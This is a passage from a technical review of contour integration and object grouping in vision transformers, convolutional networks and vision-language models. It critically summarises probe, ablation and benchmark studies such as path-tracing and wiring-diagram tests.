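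## Attention heads that follow curves in pretrained vision transformers

Some transformers learned Pathfinder pixel by pixel from labelled images. Most vision transformers learn from photographs and never receive a grouping task, but this training might still teach them to link aligned edges. Tartaglini and Lepori looked for such links in seven pretrained models, each with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, without changing the models' weights. DINO and DINOv2 had learned to produce matching outputs for different views of the same photograph, a masked autoencoder (MAE) to fill in hidden patches, two versions of CLIP to match photographs with captions, and the last two models to classify ImageNet photographs.

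### A probe for pairs of patches

Tartaglini and Lepori used a probe from earlier work by Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* The probe takes the activity of two patches in the same layer, x and y, and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

p = σ(xᵀWy + b).

Here x and y are lists of numbers, σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights W and the constant b.

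The probe multiplies the two patches' activities because adding them would not work well. Suppose one number in the activity is +1 for patches on one object and −1 for patches on another. The product is +1 for any pair on the same object and −1 for any other pair. The sum is 2 or −2 for pairs on the same object and 0 for other pairs, so no single cutoff separates the two groups.

On photographs of everyday scenes, always answering "different" gives 72.6% accuracy. The probe reached 90.2% at a layer about three quarters of the way through a large DINOv2 model. It reached 84.2% on a transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs, 82.9% on CLIP and only 76.3% on MAE.

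Li, Salehi and colleagues also tested whether DINOv2 uses this information. They shuffled the part of the activity that the probe uses among the patches of each image. A score for separating individual objects then fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, even after they retrained the output layers. Shuffling another part of the activity might have lowered the score similarly, but replacing each patch's signal with the average for its true object raised it to 37.0%. In the middle layers, the probe's scores correlated only weakly with attention weights (0.16 and 0.20), explaining at most 4% of the variance.

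A model can be accurate on photographs without using good continuation, because patches of one object are usually close together and often look alike. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) found that closeness alone separates objects of the same category with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Breaking the outline but keeping the patches

To reduce the influence of appearance and distance, Tartaglini and Lepori drew two identical copies of a random blob, in the same colour and 5 to 12 pixels apart. They trained probes to classify whether two patches came from the same copy. A second dataset used open curves 6 pixels thick instead of blobs.

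They then tested the probes on new images of the same kind and on two scrambled versions. In one, they rotated every patch of an object by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and in the other, they shuffled an object's patches among the positions the object had occupied. Both keep the patches' content but break the outline. The table gives the highest accuracy in any layer and, for scrambled images, the better result of the two versions.

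| Model | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| ImageNet, 16-pixel patches | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet, 32-pixel patches | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
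| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

Scrambling lowered accuracy in every model, usually more for curves than for blobs. On blobs, the probes kept about three quarters or more of their advantage over the 50.1% baseline (always giving the more common answer), even without an intact outline. Most of their success on blobs therefore came from other cues, such as proximity.

Continuity may also matter less than the drop suggests. The probes were trained only on intact images, so they may do worse on scrambled ones partly because those images are unfamiliar. Scrambling also destroys the object's overall shape. Training another set of probes on scrambled images would help separate these effects.

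MAE had the highest accuracy on intact blobs, although it had been the weakest model on photographs, so high accuracy on synthetic shapes does not guarantee good grouping in photographs. The difference may arise because plain blobs have one colour and one outline, while objects in photographs have varied textures and many internal edges. The MAE in the photograph study was also larger, which may have contributed.

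### The continuity index

Tartaglini and Lepori next looked for individual heads that respond to continuous curves. They took an image of a single blob and chose a target patch on its outline. For each head, they measured how much attention the neighbouring outline patches gave to the target, and kept the largest value. They then rotated the target patch by 90 or 270 degrees and measured again. The continuity index is

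S = max(1, attention with the target aligned / attention with the target rotated).

Suppose the target has two neighbours on the outline. When it is aligned, they give it 0.16 and 0.12 of their attention, and when it is rotated, they give it 0.02 and 0.01. The index is the ratio of the larger values, 0.16/0.02 = 8. If rotation instead raised the largest value to 0.20, the ratio would be 0.8 and the index would be 1, its lowest possible value. The researchers averaged over all the patches on the outline.

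The rotated target has the same pixels at the same distance from its neighbours, so neither content nor proximity can explain a high index. A head could still score high by preferring neighbouring edges with similar orientations, so the researchers also slid the target's content out of line in small steps. In the highest-scoring heads, the index peaked when the edges lined up and fell as the offset grew. Doshi and colleagues used similar sideways shifts to test AlexNet.

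The index does not measure how much attention a head gives the target. A head whose attention to the target falls from 0.008 to 0.001 also scores 8, although it gives the target less than 1% of its attention in both cases. A head with a high index is therefore selective but may have little effect on the patches.

All seven models had high-scoring heads, mostly in the first four layers. DINOv2 and MAE also had some slightly deeper, and one version of CLIP had some in later layers. Heads in two untrained transformers scored 1 in every layer except the first, so high scores in the first layer may not reflect learning, but those in later layers probably do.

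The same heads tended to score highly on different kinds of image. Tartaglini and Lepori computed the index for all 144 heads of each model on blobs, open curves and objects in ImageNet photographs. The correlation between scores on two datasets averaged 0.664 across models. This is good evidence that the heads respond to more than one kind of outline, but more than half of the variance between heads remains unexplained.

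Attention heads that follow curves work much like the association field of Field and colleagues. They link neighbouring patches in early layers, in parallel across the image, so they fit base grouping better than incremental grouping.

### Disabling the heads

To test whether the same-object information depends on these heads, Tartaglini and Lepori disabled the five with the highest index in the layers before each probe by replacing each head's output with its average value. They then measured how much the probe's accuracy fell. The heads' selectivity is the drop in accuracy on intact images minus the drop on scrambled ones.

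Every model had at least one layer where disabling the continuity heads hurt performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. For each layer, the researchers also disabled 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads from each earlier layer as the original set. Disabling the continuity heads typically had a more selective effect than disabling the random ones in at least one layer per model. In other layers, the difference was sometimes small or absent, and the researchers claim a role for these heads only in "many of the models".

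Success in one layer per model is easy to get by chance. The graphs compare the continuity heads with the middle half of the random sets, and a random set exceeds that range a quarter of the time. If 11 layers gave independent results, a random set would exceed it in at least one layer about 96% of the time. The layers are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but picking the best layer still makes the effect look stronger. Some random sets probably included continuity heads, since many models have more than five, and this would make the effect look weaker. The researchers call the results "positive, but somewhat preliminary".

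Two other studies disabled or weakened heads and measured the effect on the images the model produced, which is more direct than measuring a probe's accuracy. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) studied convexity bias, the tendency to see shapes that bulge outwards as objects. They hid the notch of a dart-shaped figure from BEiT, a transformer trained to predict hidden patches, and BEiT usually filled in the notch to make a triangle. When they scaled the output of one first-layer head to 0.3 of normal, BEiT's predictions shifted towards restoring the notch. However, they had tried several heads at many strengths, and the preference for a triangle became clear only in the last layer, so this head is one contributor among many.

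Li, Lin and colleagues disabled heads in the decoder of a masked autoencoder, the part that draws the missing patches. They ranked its 128 heads on one set of contours and tested the effect of disabling them on 40 others. Disabling the top head raised the average error in the hidden part of the contour from 0.056 to 0.060. Disabling the top 32 raised it to 0.081, about the same as when they disrupted the contour's alignment and left all heads on. But 32 heads are a quarter of the decoder's heads, so some of this damage may not be specific to contours.

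Which heads mattered most also depended on the task. The 16 most important heads for completing contours did not overlap with the 16 most important for drawing accurate boundaries in Kanizsa figures, where people see the edges of a shape that is not there. Completing a contour may therefore rely on different heads from completing a surface, though the two tasks also used different measures of error.

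### From neighbouring patches to whole objects

The continuity index measures links between adjacent patches, which are usually about 16 pixels wide. A model could chain these links over several layers to connect patches that are farther apart, but the index does not test this. The same-object probe does not test it either, because Tartaglini and Lepori pooled its accuracy over near and distant pairs.

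Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, separated the pairs by distance and found that the same-object signal weakens as patches get farther apart. For pairs on the same object, the probability that the probe called them "same" followed

P(d) = a × exp(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the straight-line distance in patches. In DINOv3 on one set of photographs, it fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted length λ was about 5.5 patches, so half of the distance-dependent part was gone after about 4 patches. Accuracy on same-object pairs also fell with object size, from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more.

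Singal considers some decline with distance unsurprising, because neighbouring patches tend to have similar features. The part that remains at long distances, c, seems to reflect the object's category. Within the range where the signal was strong, the probe often grouped two objects of the same category as one. c would be little help in path tracing, since all the paths in an image look alike. However, the results come from photographs of ordinary objects, and Singal did not measure distance along a curve.

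*Objects as Addresses* found a stronger signal in particular attention heads. It compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, matched for distance and direction. Across eight models, comparisons of the patches' overall activity scored between 0.55 and 0.63, while the best comparisons inside selected heads scored between 0.62 and 0.81. In DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE, the strongest heads were in the last layers, far from the early continuity heads.

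In these late heads, patches of one object tend to attend to the same region of the image. The study defines a patch's address as the average position it attends to. In one DINOv2 head, addresses scored 0.935 at distinguishing whether body parts belonged to the same person or to different people. Identical copies of a zebra had separate addresses, and when the researchers moved one copy, its address moved with it.

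A shared address could connect distant parts of an object without passing a label from one patch to the next. It might work poorly for two long paths that wind around each other, because their average positions could be almost the same. The early layers must also supply enough information to match each patch to the right region. Continuity heads may contribute to this, but neither study tests whether they do.

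### Spreading attention to predict human response times

Other researchers have used pretrained transformers to predict how long people take to group objects. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether the dots were on the same object. One dot was always at the centre, where participants had to keep looking, and the other was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away. The dataset has 1,020 combinations of photograph and dot position.

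People were right 90% of the time. They answered faster when the dots were closer together on the same object, but distance had little effect when the dots were on different objects. Attention spreading within the first object would produce this pattern.

The researchers simulated such a spread using affinities, which measure how similar two patches' features are in the transformer's last layer. The model starts with the patch at the central dot. At each step, it averages the affinities between every patch in the current segment and each patch outside it:

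A(j) = (1/n) × Σ_i a(i, j),

where i runs over the n patches in the segment. A patch j joins if A(j) is above a threshold and the patch is connected to the segment. For example, if a segment has two patches with affinities of 0.9 and 0.5 to a neighbour, their average is 0.7, and the neighbour joins once the threshold drops below that. The threshold falls at every step, for up to 20 steps. The number of steps until the segment reaches the second dot is the predicted response time.

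The best version used DINOv2 and had a rank correlation of 0.25 with human response times, so it explained only about 6% of the variance in the ranks. Versions using two convolutional networks had correlations of 0.10 and 0.12. People showed no distance effect for dots on different objects, but the best version predicted one because the falling threshold eventually let the segment spread beyond the first object.

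In this model, the transformer computes its features in a fixed number of layers, and the researchers' algorithm then does the spreading in separate steps. The correlation is evidence that the features contain information about which patches belong together, but not that the transformer itself traces objects step by step.

In a later study, *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) dropped the spreading and gave a small trained network only the features of the two patches under the dots. With DINOv3 features, the network judged 91.9% of the dot pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% and 72.2% for transformers of the same type trained to classify photographs. The researchers then trained such networks on human response times and tested them on new trials. The predictions from DINOv3 features matched the human times most closely and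 reproduced the effect of distance for dots on the same object, although the network took no extra steps for distant dots.

Across nine models, those whose features separated objects better also predicted response times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95. To test whether this relation is causal, the researchers trained four classification models further so that the similarities between their patches matched those in DINOv3. All four then predicted human response times better, and their accuracy on dot pairs rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points. Similarity between patches seems to affect how well a model predicts grouping times. But the readout learned from response times, so its success is weaker evidence about how people group objects than the success of a model that derives those times from its own steps.

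## From synthetic contours to recognising natural objects

Contour tasks remove most of the cues that photographs provide. In a photograph, the two sides of a mug usually share a colour and texture, and the mug often differs in brightness from the table behind it. A mechanism that links edges by their alignment may therefore be essential for dashes on a black background but add little in a photograph. On the COCO photographs, for example, stable recurrent networks performed only slightly better than a standard network.

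### A model of V1 trained on photographs

Khan, Wong and Tripp compared the two kinds of image directly in *Modeling the Role of Contour Integration in Visual Inference*. They built a recurrent model of contour integration in V1 into a larger network and trained the network on several tasks. The V1 model has separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons and learns the lateral connections between them. A control network had the same number of parameters but no recurrence.

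In the synthetic task, the network had to detect contours among randomly oriented edges. The recurrent model did better than the control and closely resembled the brain in its behaviour, neural responses and pattern of lateral connections.

Khan and colleagues also trained the model on natural images. It learned to strengthen weak contours and to judge whether two points lay on the same contour, which is the judgement Pathfinder requires for dashed contours. However, the control did as well or better on these tasks, and the researchers conclude that a contour-integration mechanism is not essential for either task.

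One possible reason is that two points on the same contour in a photograph are often close together and have similar colours on either side, so a network could answer many questions correctly without linking edges.

The best network on every task, including those with natural images, was a version of the recurrent model that did not distinguish between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so the result does not show that recurrence is useless on photographs. The brain-like version may have lost to the control because of the restrictions on its connections rather than its recurrence. A similar restriction made LocRNN harder to train.

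An earlier version of the work, *Task-Driven Learning of Contour Integration Responses in a V1 Model* (Khan, Wong and Tripp, 2020), adds a comparison with neurons. The feedforward control was about as accurate as the recurrent model, but its responses were largely inconsistent with recordings from the brain. Finding contour integration in V1 therefore does not prove that a visual task depends on it.

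Linsley, Kim and Serre (2019) found a clearer benefit from recurrence in *Optimizing a recurrent neural architecture for contour detection produces a tilt illusion*. They note that the leading computer-vision systems for contour detection were purely feedforward, although vision scientists agree that contour integration depends on recurrent processing. They suggest that existing recurrent networks lacked the right contextual mechanisms.

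*Recurrent neural circuits for perceptual grouping* describes a network designed to supply such mechanisms. Trained to find object contours in natural images, it rivalled human observers and needed far fewer training images than the best computer-vision systems. In this network, as in primate vision, a unit's response to an edge depends on the edge's surroundings. The network's accuracy depended critically on these contextual effects, which ablated versions lacked.

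These results are compatible with those of Khan and colleagues, because one design can rely on connections that another does not need. The advantage in the number of training images suggests that recurrence gives a network a useful starting assumption about contours, which a feedforward network has to learn from examples. If so, a feedforward network might learn a similar assumption with enough data.

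### Objects made of dots and short lines

Lonnqvist and colleagues looked for such an effect of data in a much larger set of networks, testing 1,038 models and 50 people on recognising everyday objects from pieces of their outlines. The objects came from 12 categories, including bananas, boots, lamps and sewing machines, with four objects in each. In a pilot experiment, at least 90% of participants had given the expected name for each category.

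The researchers extracted each object's outline from a photograph and placed small elements along it. In one version the elements were short lines that followed the outline, called segments, and in the other they were round dots with no direction, called phosphenes. Each version had nine densities, from 12% to 100% of the largest number of elements that fit on the outline without overlapping. The full outlines and the original colour photographs served as baselines.

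Half of the participants saw segments and half saw phosphenes. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and participants chose one of 12 categories, so guessing would give 8.3% accuracy. The images always went from the fewest elements to the most, so participants saw the same objects repeatedly and may have learned them. To check this, the researchers showed ten new participants only the densest fragments and the two baselines. Their accuracy on the fragments did not differ from the main group's, but with five people per version, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

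The researchers tested models in two ways. For the zero-shot test, they took 621 models that classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and mapped those classes to the 12 categories. These models had no training on fragments. For the second test, they trained a linear classifier as a probe on each model's penultimate layer, separately for every condition, using 120 fragmented images made from ImageNet photographs.

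### Accuracy at each density

People's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of elements. If x is the density in per cent, the fitted curve is

accuracy = 0.29 × ln(x) − 0.51.

Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted curves of the same form to the pretrained models. The values below are calculated from their three curves and are approximate because the published coefficients have only two decimal places.

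| Density of elements | People | Models, zero-shot | Models with a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

Doubling the number of outline elements adds about 20 percentage points for people, but only about 6 for models with a trained classifier and 3 for zero-shot models.

Most zero-shot models were close to chance. Lonnqvist and colleagues' curve shows that models with a trained classifier reached 35% accuracy, about four times chance, when 35% of the elements remained, although their text describes these models as barely above chance. At the lowest density, these models did as well as people, but they had an advantage because their classifiers had been trained on fragments of the same density, while people had practised only on other categories.

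A few models came much closer to people, who averaged 59% across conditions. The best ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional design) scored 55% with a trained classifier, and the best vision transformer scored 54%. GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, had no training on the task, but its accuracy was almost indistinguishable from people's. The researchers compared only accuracy, which does not show whether the models recognised the same objects as people.

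### What the correlation with training data can show

Among models with a trained classifier, the size of the training set was the best predictor of accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.814, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation between models. Computation per image had a correlation of only 0.334. Models began to approach human accuracy when trained on about 5 billion images.

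This correlation is less informative about contours than it looks, because of the range of models tested. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained about half of the models themselves, some on as few as 500 images. A network trained on so few images is bad at recognising objects of any kind, so its failure on fragments is little evidence of whether it can link them. Including many such networks strengthens the correlation with dataset size even if fragments pose no special difficulty.

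The models trained on the largest datasets differ from the others in more than dataset size. The researchers trained their own models on at most about 14 million images, so every model trained on more came from another group. Many of these models had learned to match images with captions, whereas most models trained on smaller datasets had learned to assign class labels. The only dataset of 5 billion images in the comparison, DFN5B, consists of captioned images. Large web collections probably also contain more drawings, logos and cartoons than ImageNet, and these could teach a model to recognise outlines directly.

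The researchers tried to separate the effects of dataset size and architecture with a multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Dataset size and computation appeared more important than architecture. But the researchers compared the factors by their t-values, which measure how confidently one can distinguish an effect from zero, and averaged these across architecture families. An architecture with a large effect but only 11 models in the study could still have a small t-value.

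Comparing models trained on the same dataset is more convincing. Among models trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%, not a significant difference. The choice between convolution and self-attention therefore seems to matter little for this task.

The comparison is less informative about recurrence. CORnet-S, the only recurrent design among the 13 families, averaged 29%, no better than several feedforward designs. But its recurrent connections were not built to link contours, and some of its 30 versions were trained on small datasets.

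Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that contour integration does not require early horizontal connections and that a network can learn it from a large enough dataset. The first conclusion is well supported if recognising fragments counts as contour integration, since feedforward networks scored among the best. It also agrees with Doshi and colleagues' results from fine-tuning AlexNet. In a summary for general readers, Lonnqvist and colleagues go further, writing that the ability can emerge "purely through massive data exposure". The evidence for this is weaker, because the models trained on the most data also differed in other ways.

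To test the effect of data alone, researchers could train one architecture with one objective on random subsets of a single large collection, from a million images to several billion. The 514 networks that Lonnqvist and colleagues trained include such series, but their largest training set is far smaller than those of the models that approached human accuracy.

### Integration bias

Recognition accuracy alone does not show whether a model uses the direction of the fragments. Lonnqvist and colleagues therefore defined integration bias as

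accuracy on segments − accuracy on phosphenes.

A model's integration bias is its accuracy on objects made of segments minus its accuracy on objects made of phosphenes. People did considerably better with segments, and so did models on average, but by a smaller margin. Models trained on more images had a higher integration bias, with a correlation of 0.594, so dataset size explained about 35% of the variation. Models with a higher integration bias were also more accurate on the fragmented objects overall. Lonnqvist and colleagues take this as evidence that contour integration explains human-level performance.

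Part of this relation follows from how they calculate the bias. A model at chance on both kinds of image has a bias of zero, however it processes contours. Suppose every model's margin above chance is a quarter larger on segments than on phosphenes. A weak model that is 4 points above chance on phosphenes would be 5 above on segments, for a bias of 1, while a strong model that is 40 above on phosphenes would be 50 above on segments, for a bias of 10. The strong model would have ten times the bias even though both benefit from direction in the same proportion.

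The same arithmetic could produce the correlation with dataset size, because more data makes models more accurate on both kinds of image. A fairer test would be to compare models that do equally well on phosphenes and check whether those with more training data do better on segments.

In a subset of 50 models, integration bias also had a correlation of 0.671 with accuracy on ImageNet photographs that had been blurred, made noisy or otherwise degraded. The correlation with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was almost the same, at 0.67. Lonnqvist and colleagues interpret the first result as a link between contour integration and robustness, but because the two correlations are so close, integration bias seems to go along with better recognition in general.

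Having receptive fields like those in the brain seemed to matter less. Across the same models, two measures of similarity to receptive field sizes in monkey V1 had correlations of 0.27 and 0.28 with accuracy on fragments. Both were close to statistical significance but did not reach it, and 50 models are too few to rule out a modest relation.

### Training on fragments

To go beyond correlations, Lonnqvist and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on ImageNet photographs and fragmented versions of them, all at the maximum density. Each batch contained the same objects as photographs and as fragments, and errors on every version counted equally.

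The networks became better at recognising fragments and acquired an integration bias, which a network trained only on photographs lacked. Adding full outlines to the photographs had less effect, so training on line drawings does not fully explain the benefit.

Training on fragments also increased shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape rather than its texture when the two conflict. Researchers measure this with images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The networks trained on fragments had a higher shape bias than a 50-layer network trained specifically for shape bias on photographs repainted in the styles of different artworks. The 50-layer network had barely half the human integration bias.

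Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that contour integration leads to shape bias, but the explanation may be simpler. Both kinds of fragment remove texture and keep the layout of the outline, which may be enough to make a network rely more on shape. One of their results suggests this, since shape bias also exceeded that of the specially trained network when the added images contained only phosphenes. These dots have no direction to align, so a network doesn't need to learn good continuation to recognise objects made of them.

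The networks trained on fragments recognised ordinary colour photographs slightly less well than the network trained only on photographs. This may be because a small network had to learn several kinds of image at once, but the researchers also used a different optimisation method for the photograph-only network. Training all the networks with the same method would show how much of the difference came from the fragments.

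Better integration of fragments did not improve ordinary recognition here, although the two were correlated across pretrained models. This is a reason to doubt that integration bias causes the better recognition in those models. A third factor, such as more varied training data, could improve both.

### Whether recognition requires linking

A network might recognise a fragmented object without linking its fragments. Every fragment in these images belongs to the object and the background is plain, so the network does not have to separate the object from anything else. In a field of Gabor elements, an observer has to find which elements form the contour. A unit with a large receptive field could respond to the rough arrangement of all the fragments, much as blurring a dotted outline makes it continuous. The network could then identify a banana from a long curved band of dots without determining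 which dot comes next.

The advantage of segments over phosphenes is also inconclusive, because a segment gives the outline's direction as well as the position that a dot marks, and a network could use this extra information at each position separately. For people, the advantage was roughly constant across densities, which would fit this explanation. An advantage that came from linking neighbours should arguably shrink when the gaps are very wide, but limits on accuracy at the lowest density make the comparison difficult.

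Turning every segment by 90 degrees would be a better control. The segments would still indicate the outline's direction, which would always be at right angles to them, but neighbouring segments would no longer line up. Field and colleagues found that people were much worse at detecting paths whose elements lay across them. If people recognised objects equally well from turned segments, alignment would not matter for this task. If they did better with aligned segments, that would be better evidence of linking, though people and models may also be less used to outlines made of strokes that lie across them. Scattering random segments around the object would also test linking, because observers would have to select the segments that belong to the object.

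A year after the original paper, the same six researchers drew more cautious conclusions from its experiment. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) write in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* that object recognition is possible without contour integration, and that human-like integration in networks is limited to coarse scales and seems independent of how well a network recognises objects in general. That independence is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.67 between integration bias and ImageNet accuracy in the 2025 paper.

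The two accounts also differ on how close the best models come to human accuracy on fragments. Herzog and colleagues write that all the networks were far below it, whereas the earlier paper reports that the largest models approached it. Herzog and colleagues' description fits the zero-shot models and the average model, but the best models with trained classifiers were within five points of the human average across conditions.

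Herzog and colleagues now ask whether recognising contours and objects are two separate processes in people as well. In Khan and colleagues' work, a network without the contour circuit could do the natural-image tasks just as well as one with it, which is a reason not to assume that the two are a single process.

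## Vision-language models tracing wires and crossing paths

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024), a test of simple geometry, included a task about following subway lines. Berman and Deng turned that task into a wiring diagram in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025). They used it with two other tasks to test nonlocal visual reasoning, their term for chaining evidence from distant parts of an image.

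They distinguish three kinds. Comparative perception means comparing two views of something that is hard to describe in words. Saccadic search means following clues that each indicate where to look next. Smooth visual search means following a continuous contour, as in path tracing.

The saccadic search task is a grid of coloured shapes, each labelled with the name of the shape to visit next. Two of the strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, did far better than the accuracy of about 9% expected from guessing. A model can put every step of this task into words by reading a label, writing it down and looking for the shape it names, whereas a wire has no labels along the way.

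### Wires of one colour or several

Each wiring diagram contains a breadboard with numbered ports, 4 to 10 components, and wires that can cross. The model has to name the component connected by wire to a given port. The prompt includes the rule that wires never turn at a crossing and two example diagrams with answers. Berman and Deng put the accuracy of guessing at 14.3%, or one in seven, because a diagram has seven components on average. Averaging the chance of a correct guess over all diagram sizes gives about 15.7%.

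In the standard version, each wire has one of five colours, chosen at random. In a control version, every wire has its own colour, so a model can find the answer by matching the colours at the two ends. In the hardest version, all wires have the same colour.

One person scored 99.5% on the standard version. All the models except Llama 3.2 beat guessing on it and improved when every wire had its own colour. On the single-colour diagrams, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 27%, or about 34 of 125 diagrams, compared with about 20 from guessing. Berman and Deng report no human score for this version.

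Accuracy above chance on the standard version is weak evidence of tracing, because a model could note the wire's colour and pick any component with a wire of that colour. If seven components have one wire each, this shortcut gives the right answer about 56% of the time.

### What crossings do to the odds

To distinguish tracing from guessing, Berman and Deng measured how two properties of the wire affected each model's success. One was the number of times it crossed other wires, and the other was the straight-line distance between its ends. They express the effects as changes in the log-odds of a correct answer,

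log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of being right. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on single-colour diagrams, each extra crossing changed the log-odds by −0.53, which multiplies the odds by 0.59. Starting from 27% accuracy, one more crossing would lower it to about 18%.

A model that traces should lose accuracy with every crossing and every extra pixel of distance. Berman and Deng predicted that this loss would be largest with one colour and smallest with unique colours, where tracing is unnecessary. The table gives the factor by which each extra crossing multiplied the odds for the three strongest models.

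| Model | One colour | Five colours | Unique colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| o4-mini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All three effects in the single-colour column are statistically significant. Outside that column, only o4-mini's effect with five colours is significant. None of the eight weaker models showed a significant effect of crossings on single-colour diagrams. Berman and Deng conclude that most models cannot trace lines.

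They call the result inconclusive for the three strongest models. These models roughly follow the predicted pattern, but their accuracy is low enough that they could be either tracing badly or using more sophisticated shortcuts. For example, a model could guess from the direction in which the wire leaves the port. Such guesses would be less accurate for long wires in crowded diagrams, which also tend to have more crossings.

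The distance measure does little to settle the question, because a model that simply favours nearby components also gets worse as the straight-line distance grows. The length along the wire would have been a better measure. Only o4-mini shows the predicted order across the three versions for both crossings and distance.

The evidence against the weaker models is also limited. Models already close to guessing have little accuracy left to lose, so crossings could hardly lower their scores. The published single-colour results for InternVL3 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL are also identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.

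### A single path that crosses itself

*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) requires models to report the whole route instead of only its end. Each image contains one continuous path made of straight segments, with a coloured shape at every corner. The model is given the starting shape and the number of shapes, and must list all the shapes in order. Its list shows where on the path it first goes wrong.

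The benchmark varies four properties of the image:

- The path crosses itself between 0 and 12 times.
- Its tortuosity, which is its length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, ranges from 1 to 9.
- It has 9 to 17 corners.
- Half of the roughly 12,400 images also contain confounding lines, grey spurs near the path that the prompt says to ignore.

Crossings had by far the largest effect. In an analysis pooling the models, they lowered the share of completely correct lists by 29 to 49 percentage points, depending on the number of crossings. They lowered accuracy on individual shapes by 15 to 34 points, compared with 2 to 14 for tortuosity and 2 to 6 for extra corners.

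The next table shows accuracy on images without confounding lines. The second-to-last column gives the share of lists that were correct up to the path's first crossing, which came after about three shapes on average. The last column gives the share that were correct over the same number of shapes on paths that never cross.

| Model | Whole list correct | Individual shapes correct | Correct up to first crossing | Same length, no crossings |
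|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 82.3% | 94.9% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 89.1% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.5% | 62.6% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8% | 46.5% | 74.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.2% | 41.9% | 72.9% | 82.7% |

Flash Lite shows the effect of crossings most clearly. If its error rate along the whole path matched the last column, it would list about 77% of 13-shape paths perfectly, but it did so for only 24.5% overall. Petrova and colleagues also measured accuracy shape by shape around the first four crossings and found that it was fairly stable before each crossing and dropped sharply at the crossing.

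The path turns only at the marked corners, so going straight is always correct at a crossing. Good continuation would therefore be enough to resolve every crossing, but the models often took the wrong branch.

After a wrong turn, the weaker models often stayed wrong. The scoring may exaggerate this, because it compares the model's list of shapes with the correct list position by position. If a model skips one shape and then follows the path perfectly, every later shape still counts as an error.

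Confounding lines reduced accuracy less than crossings did, but their effect accumulated. The more spurs a model had already passed, the less accurate it became, even compared with matched paths without spurs.

On a separate set of paths arranged in rows or columns, models also generally did better when the path ran left to right, in normal reading order, than when it ran right to left. Some correct answers may therefore come from listing shapes in reading order rather than from tracing. This bias does not explain the effect of crossings, which hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the path's overall direction.

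### Contour following or unstable grounding

Berman and Deng attribute the failures to the models not following contours. Petrova and colleagues instead propose that the models' visual grounding is unstable. On this view, a model can follow a path for some distance but does not return to the image reliably enough when it has to choose between two continuations.

The two sets of results conflict less than the two diagnoses do. Suppose a model follows wires perfectly between crossings and chooses correctly at 80% of crossings. After six crossings, it would be on the right wire 26% of the time. An endpoint accuracy of 27% is therefore compatible with fairly good tracing between crossings.

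Listing the shapes also makes the task easier, because each name the model writes records its place on the path, and the next step only has to link one shape to its neighbour. In the wiring task, the model has to complete the whole chain before it can answer. On a subset of 480 hard paths, GPT-5.4 used no reasoning tokens, meaning it wrote nothing before its list, and still got 47.3% of the lists completely right. It must have linked neighbouring shapes inside the network, but it did not have to link the whole path at once.

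The two studies also tested different models about a year apart, so some of the difference may reflect improvements in the models. Running the same models on both tasks would help separate these explanations.

Unstable grounding remains a hypothesis, because Petrova and colleagues measured only the models' answers. They cite other studies in which attention to the image weakened as responses grew longer. But the sharp drop at crossings might also arise earlier, when the vision encoder divides the image into patches and both lines fall into the same patch. Testing models on lines that never cross would avoid this ambiguity.

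### Direct answers from newer models

The newest results differ greatly between benchmarks. *Visual Scaffolding* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 360 images of three to seven curves that cross but never branch. A model must pair up all the endpoints, and one wrong pair makes the whole answer wrong. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to turn drawings of curves, arrow chains and mazes into photorealistic images, for example of ropes on driftwood. Its benchmark has five tracing tasks with five images each.

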